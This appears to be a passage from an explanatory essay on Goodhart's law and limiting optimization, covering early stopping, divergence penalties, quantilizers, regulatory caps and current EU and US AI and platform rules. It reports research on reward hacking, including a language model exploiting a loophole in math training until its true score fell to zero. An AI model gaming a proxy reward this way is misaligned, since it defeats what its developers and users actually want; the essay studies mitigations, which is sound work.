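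Suppose instead that the jump comes from video makers, who give up careful work once the average intensity across the whole audience passes T. If 1 percent of viewers are at x = 10 and the rest at x = 4, the average is 4.06, and the makers have no reason to change. The viewers in the trial would get the full promised value of 50, with no divergence. An operator who relied on this result and moved everyone to 10 would cross the threshold.

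If a share q of viewers is at x = 10, the average intensity is 4 + 6q. The trial would reveal a threshold at 7 only once it included half the audience, and by then the damage would be done. Expanding the trial gradually from 1 percent to 10 and then 50 doesn't solve the problem. Each expansion raises the average intensity, so the regulator is again approaching the threshold in small steps, with the same total risk.

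A better trial would cover a whole community, such as one country whose viewers mostly watch local video makers. Portland State University's *Scientific Adaptive Management*, a set of teaching notes on managing ecosystems, similarly suggests treating separate bays of a lake as separate experiments. A jump in one country would give other countries a warning, although the first country might not recover. The trial would be less informative if the video makers also had a large audience abroad, since they would respond to that audience too.

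According to the notes, small activities can also add up to a larger impact, which a regulator who approves each trial separately could overlook. If several platforms share the same video makers, and a sandbox admits fifty trials at x = 10, each on a different 1 percent of the combined audience, the average intensity rises from 4 to 7.

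## How can optimization be limited, and what does a limit cost?

No one can directly set the amount of optimization, x, in a real system, so anyone who wants to cap it has to limit something else. Developers can stop training early, penalize a system for moving away from familiar behavior, or keep it from always choosing the top-scoring option. A regulator outside the company has cruder tools, such as restricting the data a system may use.

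### Stopping early

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for deciding when to stop training that doesn't require the developer to measure the target. The developer needs only an upper bound, expressed as an angle, on how much the proxy and the target could differ.

Suppose a video platform can raise watch time, its proxy for viewer satisfaction, by matching videos better to viewers' interests or by adding cliffhangers. One unit of either adds 1 to watch time. A unit of matching also adds 3 to satisfaction, the target, while a unit of cliffhangers subtracts 1. With matching on the horizontal axis of a graph and cliffhangers on the vertical, watch time rises fastest in the direction (1, 1) and satisfaction in the direction (3, −1). The angle between these directions is about 63 degrees. If the angle were zero, the proxy and the target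 would rank all policies identically. At any angle below 90 degrees, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises the target.

At first, satisfaction therefore rises by 2 each time the platform adds one unit each of matching and cliffhangers. But after three units of matching, every viewer gets the best match available, and only cliffhangers can raise watch time further. If the platform continues to the maximum of six units of cliffhangers, satisfaction falls from 6 to 3.

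In the general version, the graph has an axis for every action in every situation, and a system's position shows how often it takes each action, with later actions counting for less. The possible positions form a solid with flat faces. Training moves the system roughly in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then along that face until it reaches another and turns again. The true reward may start to fall at any turn, and the risk grows as training continues because each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction.

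This gives a third shape, between the smooth platform and the threshold platform. The true reward is continuous at a boundary, but its slope can change from positive to negative there, and measurements taken before the boundary don't reveal the change.

Karwowski and colleagues show that training should stop when

proxy gain ÷ size of the policy change < sin(θ) × size of the proxy reward,

where θ is the largest angle the developer considers possible. Beyond that point, at least one target within the angle θ would be falling, and the developer can't rule out that it is the real one. In the example, the size of the proxy reward is the length of (1, 1), about 1.41, and sin(63°) is about 0.89, so training should stop when the gain drops below 1.26. Along the diagonal the gain is 1.41. With cliffhangers alone it is 1, so the platform stops at the peak.

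The guarantee fails if the developer sets θ too low. With a bound of 40 degrees, training would stop only at a gain below 0.91, so the platform would continue until satisfaction fell to 3. Setting θ too high is safe but can stop training too early. Suppose viewers enjoy cliffhangers, and each unit adds 1 to their satisfaction. The true angle is then 27 degrees, but a developer who allows for 63 will stop at a satisfaction of 12 when it could have reached 15.

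### How much early stopping costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They paired true rewards with proxies at various angles and trained agents under increasing optimization pressure. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell. Early stopping prevented every fall, but on average it lost 10 to 44 percent of the true reward, depending on the type of world. The table gives the losses for one of the two training methods; the other gave similar results.

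| Simulated world | Average loss | Median loss | Loss exceeded in a quarter of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections between situations | 10% | 0.1% | 15% |
| Branching tree | 20% | 10% | 36% |
| Grid | 29% | 21% | 46% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 36% | 70% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% | 72% |

These losses already account for the falls that the rule prevented, so in these worlds a developer who cared only about the average would have done better without it. Stopping did help in some runs. Where the true reward would otherwise have fallen, the trend line suggests that stopping helped only if the fall exceeded about a fifth of the range between the worst and best possible policies, though the line explains less than a quarter of the variation. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly for cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

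They also describe a less wasteful version. The developer trains until the stopping rule applies, then gets a better measurement of the target, such as expert judgment. The developer uses it to improve the proxy and narrow the angle, and training can continue. They prove that this procedure ends at the best policy if the measurements keep improving, but they don't test it. The procedure combines precaution with adaptation, because each limit holds only until the developer improves the proxy.

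The search for a stopping point may be simpler in some systems. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines methods that choose among a model's answers and have a single setting for how strongly they optimize. It proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward either moves in only one direction as the setting increases or turns exactly once. The paper calls the turning point a "hacking threshold," although it is a peak like x = 8 on the smooth platform, with no jump. If the true reward rises and then falls, a developer can be sure that no stronger setting will do better than the peak. The proof doesn't cover a model that is still training and may change its strategy several times.

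### Staying close to familiar behavior

Chatbot developers already use another limit. They start from a reference model whose behavior they consider acceptable, and subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the new model moves away from it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains that this can work because a proxy is usually correlated with the target under ordinary behavior, and the penalty keeps the system close to that behavior. The paper proves that a suitable penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward. The stronger the original correlation, the smaller the penalty can be.

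The developer still has to measure that correlation, and the result depends on whose behavior the developer observes. Laidlaw and colleagues found that average speed in a traffic simulation was clearly correlated with shorter commutes when the cars drove much as people do. Pan and colleagues, who created the benchmark that Laidlaw's team used, had found a negative correlation for average speed on the highway. A regulator who accepted a company's correlation without asking how the company chose the reference behavior could approve a penalty that is far too small.

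The usual penalty uses KL divergence to compare the probabilities of individual actions, but KL divergence is also an unreliable measure of how intensely a system optimizes. Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing how often the system ends up in each situation instead. Suppose a car has an extra 1 percent chance of leaving the road each second. Its actions hardly differ from a normal car's, but after five minutes there is a 95 percent chance that it has left the road.

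They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which rises more sharply when rare behavior becomes common. If a system goes from doing something 0.1 percent of the time to 10 percent, KL divergence is 0.37 and chi-squared is 9.8. If it goes from 10 percent to 50, KL divergence is 0.51 and chi-squared is 1.8. A KL penalty would therefore be smaller for a hundredfold increase in a rare behavior than for a fivefold increase in an ordinary one.

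In all four of their settings (traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a chatbot), penalties based on situations led to a higher true reward than penalties based on actions. In some, they struggled to find an action-based penalty that prevented hacking and still allowed much improvement over the reference. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the same idea to developers who want to prepare for the worst target consistent with a given correlation.

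A well-chosen limit on optimization may not reduce the true score. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a small model on math problems that contained a loophole and tested it on problems without one. Under ordinary training with a weak KL penalty, the true score peaked at 0.51 and fell to zero after two passes through the data. The researchers also trained a copy of the model briefly on clean examples, recorded the main directions in which its parameters moved, and allowed later training to change the parameters only in those directions. Depending on how many directions they allowed, the true score after two passes was 0.51 to 0.53, and its peak was slightly higher than under ordinary training. They tested only one model and one loophole, and they needed examples known to be clean.

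### Choosing at random from the best

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different limit called a *quantilizer*. It ranks ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and picks one at random from the top few percent. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her main result. If the system picks from the top 10 percent, its expected harm is at most 10 times that of ordinary behavior, and if it picks from the top 1 percent, at most 100 times.

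Suppose the video platform's engineers might ordinarily try any of 1,000 ranking changes, with predicted values spread evenly from 0 to 50. One of them, the change with the highest predicted value, crosses a threshold and loses 30.

| The platform picks from | Average promise | Chance of crossing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes | 25 | 0.1% | 25 |
| The top 10% | 47.5 | 1% | 47.2 |
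| The top 1% | 49.75 | 10% | 46.75 |
| Only the best | 50 | 100% | 20 |

The quantilizer gives up very little of the potential benefit and avoids nearly all of the risk. The best choice here is to pick from the top 3.5 percent, which gives an expected value of about 48.3.

This protection depends on harmful actions being rare in ordinary behavior. If 5 percent of the engineers' usual changes crossed the threshold, and all of them ranked in the top 10 percent, half of the quantilizer's choices would be harmful. Repetition also weakens the protection. A platform that takes a 1 percent risk every day has a 63 percent chance of crossing the threshold within 100 days. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

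Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much *better* an action can be than the proxy suggests. Without that limit, ordinary behavior might look harmless on average because a few hidden benefits offset some severe hidden harms, and the quantilizer might select mostly the harmful actions.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the ordinary behavior. On all three, the quantilizers outperformed systems that maximized the proxy. But they clearly outperformed imitation of the demonstrations only on a hopping robot task. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. If people already do a task well, copying them may be a better limit than a quantilizer.

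### What can a regulator limit from outside?

All these methods require access to the training process or to the options a system chooses from. An outside regulator could more easily restrict the personal data a system uses, how often the operator retrains it, which actions it may take, or how much weight it gives to one metric.

The cliffhanger example shows that the choice of limit matters. Suppose a data restriction lowers the limit on matching from three units to two, because the platform knows less about each viewer. The platform then runs out of useful improvements sooner and still adds all six units of cliffhangers.

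| Limit | Satisfaction if viewers dislike cliffhangers | Satisfaction if viewers enjoy them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 15 |
| Early stopping with θ = 63° | 6 | 12 |
| Less personal data | 0 | 12 |
| Ban on cliffhangers | 9 | 9 |

The data restriction makes viewers worse off in both cases, although it could still be worthwhile for privacy. It would work better if the platform needed personal data mainly for the harmful part, such as finding the viewers who have the most trouble switching off. If the two cases are equally likely, the ban, early stopping and no limit each give an average of 9. The regulator's choice among them then depends on how much it wants to avoid the worst outcome.

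Restricting actions is best when the regulator knows which action causes the harm. A rule against waiting on the ramp would have stopped Pan and colleagues' highway agents from exploiting the average-speed metric, and would have had almost no downside. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim argues that such restrictions are especially important for systems that act on the world. For instance, a system that kills birds to protect crops may use a model that leaves out the fact that the birds also eat insects. A penalty on large side effects wouldn't help, because the system would use the same model to predict them. But somebody has to specify which actions are permitted, and Laidlaw and colleagues object that this merely shifts the difficulty from specifying the reward to specifying the constraints.

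Retraining less often gives auditors time to measure the target between versions. It would also keep a recommender from undoing a correction, as one did after a well-being campaign. But an operator allowed to retrain only once a year could make a year's worth of changes at once, so the regulator would also need to limit the size of each change.

A limit on a metric's weight is more useful against smooth divergence than against a threshold. Suppose the smooth platform must base half of its ranking on a satisfaction survey that detects half of the divergence. It would settle at about x = 9.4 instead of 10, and the loss compared with the best setting would fall from 2.5 to about 1.2. On the threshold platform, the survey would detect nothing before the jump, so the operator could still cross the threshold.

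### The benefits a limit gives up

Castro and McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, argue in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that limits like these do more harm than good. They propose that governments let most innovations proceed and regulate specific problems as they arise. They point out that precaution has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. For example, after Illinois required written consent for collecting biometric data, Nest left face recognition out of the doorbells it sold there, and Google blocked people in the state from using an art app. They also warn that if every change to an algorithm needed approval, systems that keep learning could need approval constantly.

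Their largest figures are poor evidence about the cost of a limit. They quote a forecast that driverless vehicles could create $7 trillion of value by 2050, but this is an estimate for a whole industry, and even a strict safety rule would prevent only part of that value. Their report that Europe's data protection law reduced small online advertising firms' market share by 30 percent is closer to a measured cost, but it doesn't show how much value consumers lost. There seem to be few good measurements of how much limits on data, retraining or metric weights cost the public.

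The laboratory results give the objection some support. Early stopping reduced the true reward of Karwowski and colleagues' agents by up to 44 percent on average, and in most of their runs the true reward would not have fallen without it. But the size of the reduction varied enormously, and Deng and colleagues' restriction on training had no measurable downside. The objection is therefore stronger against broad limits than against ones aimed at a known failure.

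Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on the loss it prevents. Suppose a limit reduces the video platform's value of 40 units per quarter by 10 percent, or 4 units. It is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a permanent loss of 30 units by more than 13 percentage points. A limit that reduces value by 44 percent would have to lower that chance by 59 points. But if the operator could reverse the loss within one quarter, preventing it once in ten years would save an average of only 0.75 units per quarter, and even the 10 percent limit would be a mistake.

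ITIF agrees that precaution makes sense for nuclear power because an error there can be catastrophic. It favors a lighter approach elsewhere because it believes most innovations pose "modest and not irreversible risks." The disagreement is therefore largely about facts. A regulator can accept ITIF's argument about delivery robots and still want a cap on a video platform if they believe its ranking algorithm could permanently drive out careful video makers.

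### When the limit becomes a proxy

A limit on something measurable also gives the operator a new number to game. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how legal rules fail when their proxies stop serving the rules' purpose. In 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so legally it was never in orbit.

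Companies do the same. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia modified its leading chips to fit within the limits. The government banned the modified versions a year later. The new rule took effect within a week of its announcement, so most of the delay came before the announcement.

A proxy can also fail without anyone gaming it. In 1991, American export rules defined a supercomputer as one that could perform more than 195 million operations per second. Ordinary computers soon exceeded this, and by the end of 2000 the government had raised the limit to 85 billion. By then, buyers could link unrestricted computers together to exceed any limit, but the government kept this type of control until 2006. Limits on the computing power used to train AI models could become outdated in a similar way, since developers keep finding ways to train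 equally capable models with less.

The article's cases don't show how often such rules fail, because every case is a failure. The article also defends many imperfect proxies. A 55-mile-per-hour speed limit forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but it is much easier to obey and enforce than an instruction to drive safely. The article recommends using fewer proxies where possible, writing a rule's purpose into its text, reviewing whether the rule still works, and updating it quickly. It concedes that little evidence exists on whether purpose clauses help, and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality.

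If the regulator limited watch time to half the weight in the video platform's ranking, the operator could give the other half to the number of videos finished, which cliffhangers also increase. The platform would comply with the limit but behave much as before. A purpose clause stating that the rule aims to reduce reliance on measures of attention would make this substitution easier to challenge in court.

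Reviews matter even if the operator is honest. Suppose the regulator believes the threshold T is 7 and limits computing power to the amount that now produces x = 5. If better software raises the intensity that this much computing power produces by 20 percent a year, the platform will reach 7 in less than two years without breaking the rule. To stay below the threshold, a regulator who reviews the limit every three years would have to set it initially at the computing power that produces about x = 4, while one who reviews it every year could begin at 5.8.

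## Which shape do today's AI rules assume?

Lawmakers and AI companies have written reviews, caps and triggers into their rules. None of the main rules describes a divergence curve, so we can only infer the shape they assume from how they work. A rule that requires operators to measure harm and adjust suits smooth divergence. A fixed limit suits a threshold, but officials may also want one because it is easy to check. A number in a law is therefore weak evidence that lawmakers believed in a threshold at that point, and even weaker evidence that one exists.

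Europe's Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If the EU's population changes enough, the European Commission, the EU's executive, must adjust this figure to keep it at 10 percent of the population. The threshold is based on population size and isn't meant to mark the point at which a platform becomes dangerous.

### Europe's cycle of assessment and correction

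Platforms above this size must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, as Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* Independent auditors check their compliance every year. The Act does not limit watch time or how strongly a platform may personalize its feed. This approach fits the smooth case best because it relies on platforms finding and reducing harm before too much builds up.

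The European Commission has applied this duty most thoroughly to TikTok. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), it criticized infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations. In the Commission's view, TikTok disregarded important signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. In July the Commission objected to similar features on Instagram and Facebook, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026).

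After findings in July about minors' accounts, the Commission issued a third set of findings against TikTok on November 6, this time about the ranking itself. Officials told Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. Investigators worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to analyze about 20,000 videos, deliberately choosing ones that were legal and within TikTok's rules. Officials said that such videos can seem harmless one at a time but do damage when a feed supplies hundreds or thousands about the same subject, such as sadness or body image.

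This is a claim about dose, but the officials didn't say how the harm changes with the number of videos watched, or at what number it begins. It could grow steadily with each video, or jump at a different point for each viewer. TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want. This would change the proxy without capping optimization. According to the Commission, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. Both effects probably fade because the ranking keeps learning from viewing time, so the change might make them last longer. But stated preferences are a proxy too, and when Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based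 on them, it showed users fewer posts from political opponents.

The cycle's main weakness is its lag. The Commission opened the TikTok investigation more than two years before the November finding, and officials said they spent two and a half years building their investigative tools. The smooth video platform, even at 0.25 per quarter, would go from its best setting, x = 8, to x = 10 in two years, before a preliminary finding.

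All three sets of findings against TikTok are still preliminary. In the addictive-design case, TikTok can still examine the file and reply, and the Commission consults an advisory board before it decides (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The largest possible fine is 6 percent of worldwide turnover, or about €1.8 billion on an estimated turnover of €30 billion. Later cases may go faster, since the Commission now has its tools and says it is looking beyond TikTok.

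Platforms may already have some of the measurements that regulators need. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. The company reportedly withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10 percent of its users. A regulator could use such a comparison to judge how well the changes work. But the group included a 16-year-old who took his own life after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Whether or not the changes would have helped him, a regulator can't assume that the harm under study is reversible.

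*Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) argues that Europe should now set clear, binding design rules. Regulators would then not have to prove the same harm again for every platform, but the rules could lock in today's understanding of which designs cause that harm.

### Fixed limits for children

The European Commission proposed such rules for minors on September 17, 2026, in the KIDS Act. The act would bar social media and video platforms from using designs intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Galissaire lists autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, and rewards for returning regularly among the targets. The proposal still needs the support of the European Parliament and member states, as Smalley (2026) notes in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements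 into law*.

The proposal would also limit children of 13 and 14 to a restricted account that a parent sets up, with at most one hour of use a day on each service. Parents could lower this cap but not raise it, according to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* ("The planned EU KIDS Act"). California's SB 976, a 2024 law, is less strict. Its parental controls limit a child's personalized feed to one hour a day by default, but parents can change the setting.

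An hour is easy to understand and enforce, which probably explains the choice better than any known threshold does. The US Surgeon General's *Social Media and Youth Mental Health* (2023) reports that adolescents who spend more than three hours a day on social media face double the risk of poor mental health. This doesn't establish a threshold at three hours, because a risk that rises smoothly can produce the same result. Suppose the risk is 10 percent plus 4 percentage points for every daily hour. If the lighter users average one hour and the heavier users 4.5, their risks are 14 and 28 percent, exactly double, with no jump. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the difference social media causes.

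A daily cap limits exposure but not optimization intensity. The platform could still run its ranking at x = 10 during the permitted hour. A child who would otherwise have watched for three hours would spend a third as long with the same ranking. That would help if harm grows with time spent, but less if a few minutes of the wrong videos are enough to cause harm.

California's law and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, do restrict the ranking. With some exceptions, platforms need a parent's consent to give minors feeds that select posts using data about them. Both laws in effect turn personalization off rather than set it at the best level. Lawmakers might choose this because they suspect a threshold at a low level of personalization, or because inspectors can check whether a feed uses personal data more easily than they can measure its harm. But the restriction could also remove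 useful matching and leave the cliffhangers in place.

Neither state law lets officials adjust the restriction continually, and both have been slow to take full effect. A federal appeals court let most of California's law stand in September 2025 but blocked a provision on hiding "like" counts. California's law requires platforms to begin checking users' ages in January 2027. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state attorney general issues final rules. She published a draft of them in September 2025.

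The KIDS Act would regulate ranking more mildly. According to Martin, it would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children, a provision that officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired. If courts read "solely" literally, the limit would have little effect. The smooth platform could comply by giving a perfect measure of satisfaction 1 percent of the weight in its ranking and watch time the other 99 percent, and it would then settle at about x = 9.98 instead of 10.

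### An off switch for adults

For adults, the Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, presented on November 11, 2026, would require services to let users disable features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or can reasonably be foreseen to do so (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). The proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026).

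Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness, But Still Want Users To Do the Work*, reports that the Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She works for European Digital Rights, which campaigns for stronger protections, and fears the result will be like cookie banners, with confusing settings that annoy everyone. The Commission's finding in February that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss gives her some support. An off switch should work better than a reminder because it removes the feature, but only for people who use it.

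The switch makes most sense if the harm to each user depends on that user's own settings and stops when the feature is off. It works less well against a shared threshold. Suppose video makers give up careful work when the average intensity across the audience passes 7. The platform's default intensity is 10, and the switch lowers it to 4 for anyone who uses it. If 10 percent of viewers use the switch, the average falls only to 9.4, and half of the audience would have to use it to bring the average down to 7. If the features were off by default, the average would stay below 7 until half of the audience had turned them on.

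The evidence for the proposal covers the size of the harm but not its shape. The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. Even if this total is right, it could consist of small losses to many people or severe losses to a few who crossed a threshold.

EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says that Parliament and national governments have yet to take positions on the Act, and that its rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force. From then on, the Commission could add deceptive designs to a blacklist by *delegated act*, a measure it adopts itself under powers granted in the law, which would be easier than passing the Act in the first place. The proposal contains a similar power for addictive features. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and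 Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome these powers but want them to cover the whole blacklist, including unfair practices offline. The blog expects disputes over how far the Commission may extend outright bans without going back to lawmakers.

### Numbers that start duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some practices without setting a numerical threshold, and it also sets a numerical threshold without banning what exceeds it. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. This ban depends on the technique, its effect on people's decisions and the harm, not on how hard the operator optimizes. The Act presents no evidence that manipulation becomes harmful at a particular intensity.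 A video platform that only ranks videos by watch time might fall outside the ban even if viewers regret the time they spend, because a regulator would have to show both a prohibited technique and significant harm.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer may still train and release the model, but must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less computing power. These provisions suggest that lawmakers saw the threshold as a way to choose which models to examine, rather than as the point at which models become dangerous.

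American states use similar triggers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the two newest.

| Law | Main trigger | Duties include | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model trained with more than 10^25 operations | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | Duties since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
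| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Annual independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

California's computing trigger is ten times as high as Europe's. If danger jumped at one of these triggers, the other would be off by a factor of ten. The two legislatures may have had different risks in mind, but neither law includes measurements of harm above and below its trigger. Revenue has even less to do with any physical threshold. Two companies could train identical models and have different duties because one sells more. A revenue test still makes practical sense, since the larger company can better afford the paperwork.

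Computing power is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. This makes it useful for deciding when to start examining a model, even if it is a poor predictor of what the developer will find. All four laws in the table use a fixed cutoff to start monitoring and disclosure, and none of these cutoffs is itself a cap on optimization. The laws seem to assume that a dangerous threshold may exist somewhere among the largest models, and that the regulator doesn't know where.

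A fixed legal threshold can also create a misleading jump in the data. If many developers stop just below 10^25 operations to avoid extra duties, few models will fall just above the threshold, and safety practices will differ sharply on its two sides. A researcher who looked only at those data might mistake the legal threshold for a natural boundary.

Changing these rules can take much longer than training a new model. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, compared eight EU digital laws and found that about three-quarters required some collection of data on their effects. But only the Commission could start a revision, and six had clauses such as "where appropriate" that made reviews optional in practice. Reviews typically came every three to five years. The AI Act schedules annual reviews of its bans and its list of high-risk uses. Schrepel considers even a year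 far too slow, although the smooth platform loses little from a one-year lag if its pace is moderate.

Reviewing a rule also doesn't, by itself, change it. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, but changing the ban on manipulation takes new legislation. In California, a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature acts. Broad duties partly make up for this. The Commission could apply the Digital Services Act to TikTok's ranking without amending it, because the Act requires platforms to consider their recommender systems when they assess and reduce risks but doesn't specify how those systems must work.

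### Thresholds that companies set

California leaves the search for dangerous thresholds largely to the companies. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The state can fine a developer for breaking its framework, but the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This may be the fastest way to update any of these limits, and the regulated company controls it.

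Most company frameworks base their triggers on what a model can do, such as giving serious help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. These abilities are more directly related to the harm than a count of operations is. But setting a trigger at a certain level of ability doesn't show that danger jumps there, since help with a weapon can increase gradually and the company has to decide how much is too much.

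Some frameworks add a safety buffer. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time *effective compute*, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, had grown sixfold. The tests were meant to warn if a model might reach a dangerous ability before the next round. Suppose that ability appears at 100 units of effective compute. A model that passes at 20 units might not be tested again until 120, so the tests have to give a warning for any model above about 17 units. This margin covers only the gap between tests. A developer who is unsure whether the ability appears at 100 units or at 50 needs a larger one.

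Anthropic has gone further by acting on a forecast. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that can be met by either an observed or an expected speed-up. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, the company said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress," not on what it had observed from current models. The timing was precautionary because the company did not wait for proof that it had crossed the threshold. This doesn't imply that there is a sudden change at the threshold, and declaring it met protects the public only if stronger safeguards follow.

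A forecast can make up for lag. Suppose the video platform raises intensity by 0.25 per quarter, its regulator believes T is 7, and any correction takes a year. A regulator who waits to observe x = 7 will stop the platform at 8. One who acts when the platform is expected to reach 7 within a year will give the order at 6 and stop it at 7. But if the platform's pace doubles just after the order, it will still reach 8. A forecast trigger therefore needs a margin for errors in estimating both the pace and the threshold, especially when AI may be speeding up its own development.

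## Will competitors hold back on their own?

A company that sets its own limits can lose business to rivals that don't. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Two months later, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that, in theory, each of them could have slowed down at any time.

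Competitors can cross a shared threshold even when crossing it leaves all of them worse off. Suppose five video platforms depend on the same video makers, who permanently stop doing careful work once the platforms' average intensity passes T. An operator running at intensity x gains 10x − x²/2 and loses 30 if the average crosses T, which is again equally likely to lie anywhere from 4 to 10. A single owner of all five platforms would stop at x = 5, as before. But an independent operator who adds a unit of intensity raises the average by only 0.2, which adds 1 instead of 5 to its own expected loss, so it continues to x = 9. If all five do this, each has an expected value of 24.5 instead of 32.5, and the chance of crossing rises from one in six to five in six.

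If everyone knew that T was 7, all five operators could stay there without an agreement. An operator who went to 10 while the others stayed at 7 would gain 4.5 and lose 30. But all five could also end up at 10. If four operators are at 10, the average will be at least 8 whatever the fifth does, so the fifth has no reason to hold back.

### How narrow must the uncertainty be?

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how much uncertainty this kind of restraint can survive. In their model, identical countries each decide how much to cut emissions, and all of them suffer if the total cut falls short of a threshold. The threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between Qmin and Qmax. Safety can be self-enforcing only if

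Qmax − Qmin ≤ X / (cB − b).

Here X is each country's loss if the group misses the threshold, and cB is the cost of one more unit of the most expensive cuts needed for safety. Each country gains b from every unit that anyone cuts, even if the group misses the threshold.

A country that cuts one unit less saves cB − b. It also raises the chance of disaster by 1/(Qmax − Qmin), which adds X/(Qmax − Qmin) to its own expected loss. If the range from Qmin to Qmax is wide, one unit hardly changes the chance of disaster, so the saving is larger than the added loss. A self-interested country ignores the losses to other countries.

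Barrett and Dannenberg tested the formula on 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group, and everyone lost €15 if the group's total fell short of the threshold. So X = 15, cB = 1 and b = 0.05, and safety can be self-enforcing only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. With a range of 10, withholding one expensive chip saves a student €0.95 but adds €1.50 to the expected loss. With a range of 20, it adds only €0.75, which is less than the saving.

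The threshold averaged 150 chips in every version. Players announced pledges, which were not binding, and then made a single anonymous contribution.

| Possible thresholds | Average group total | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 4 for certain; the other 6 had a 30–80% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | None | 55% |
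| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | None | 46% |
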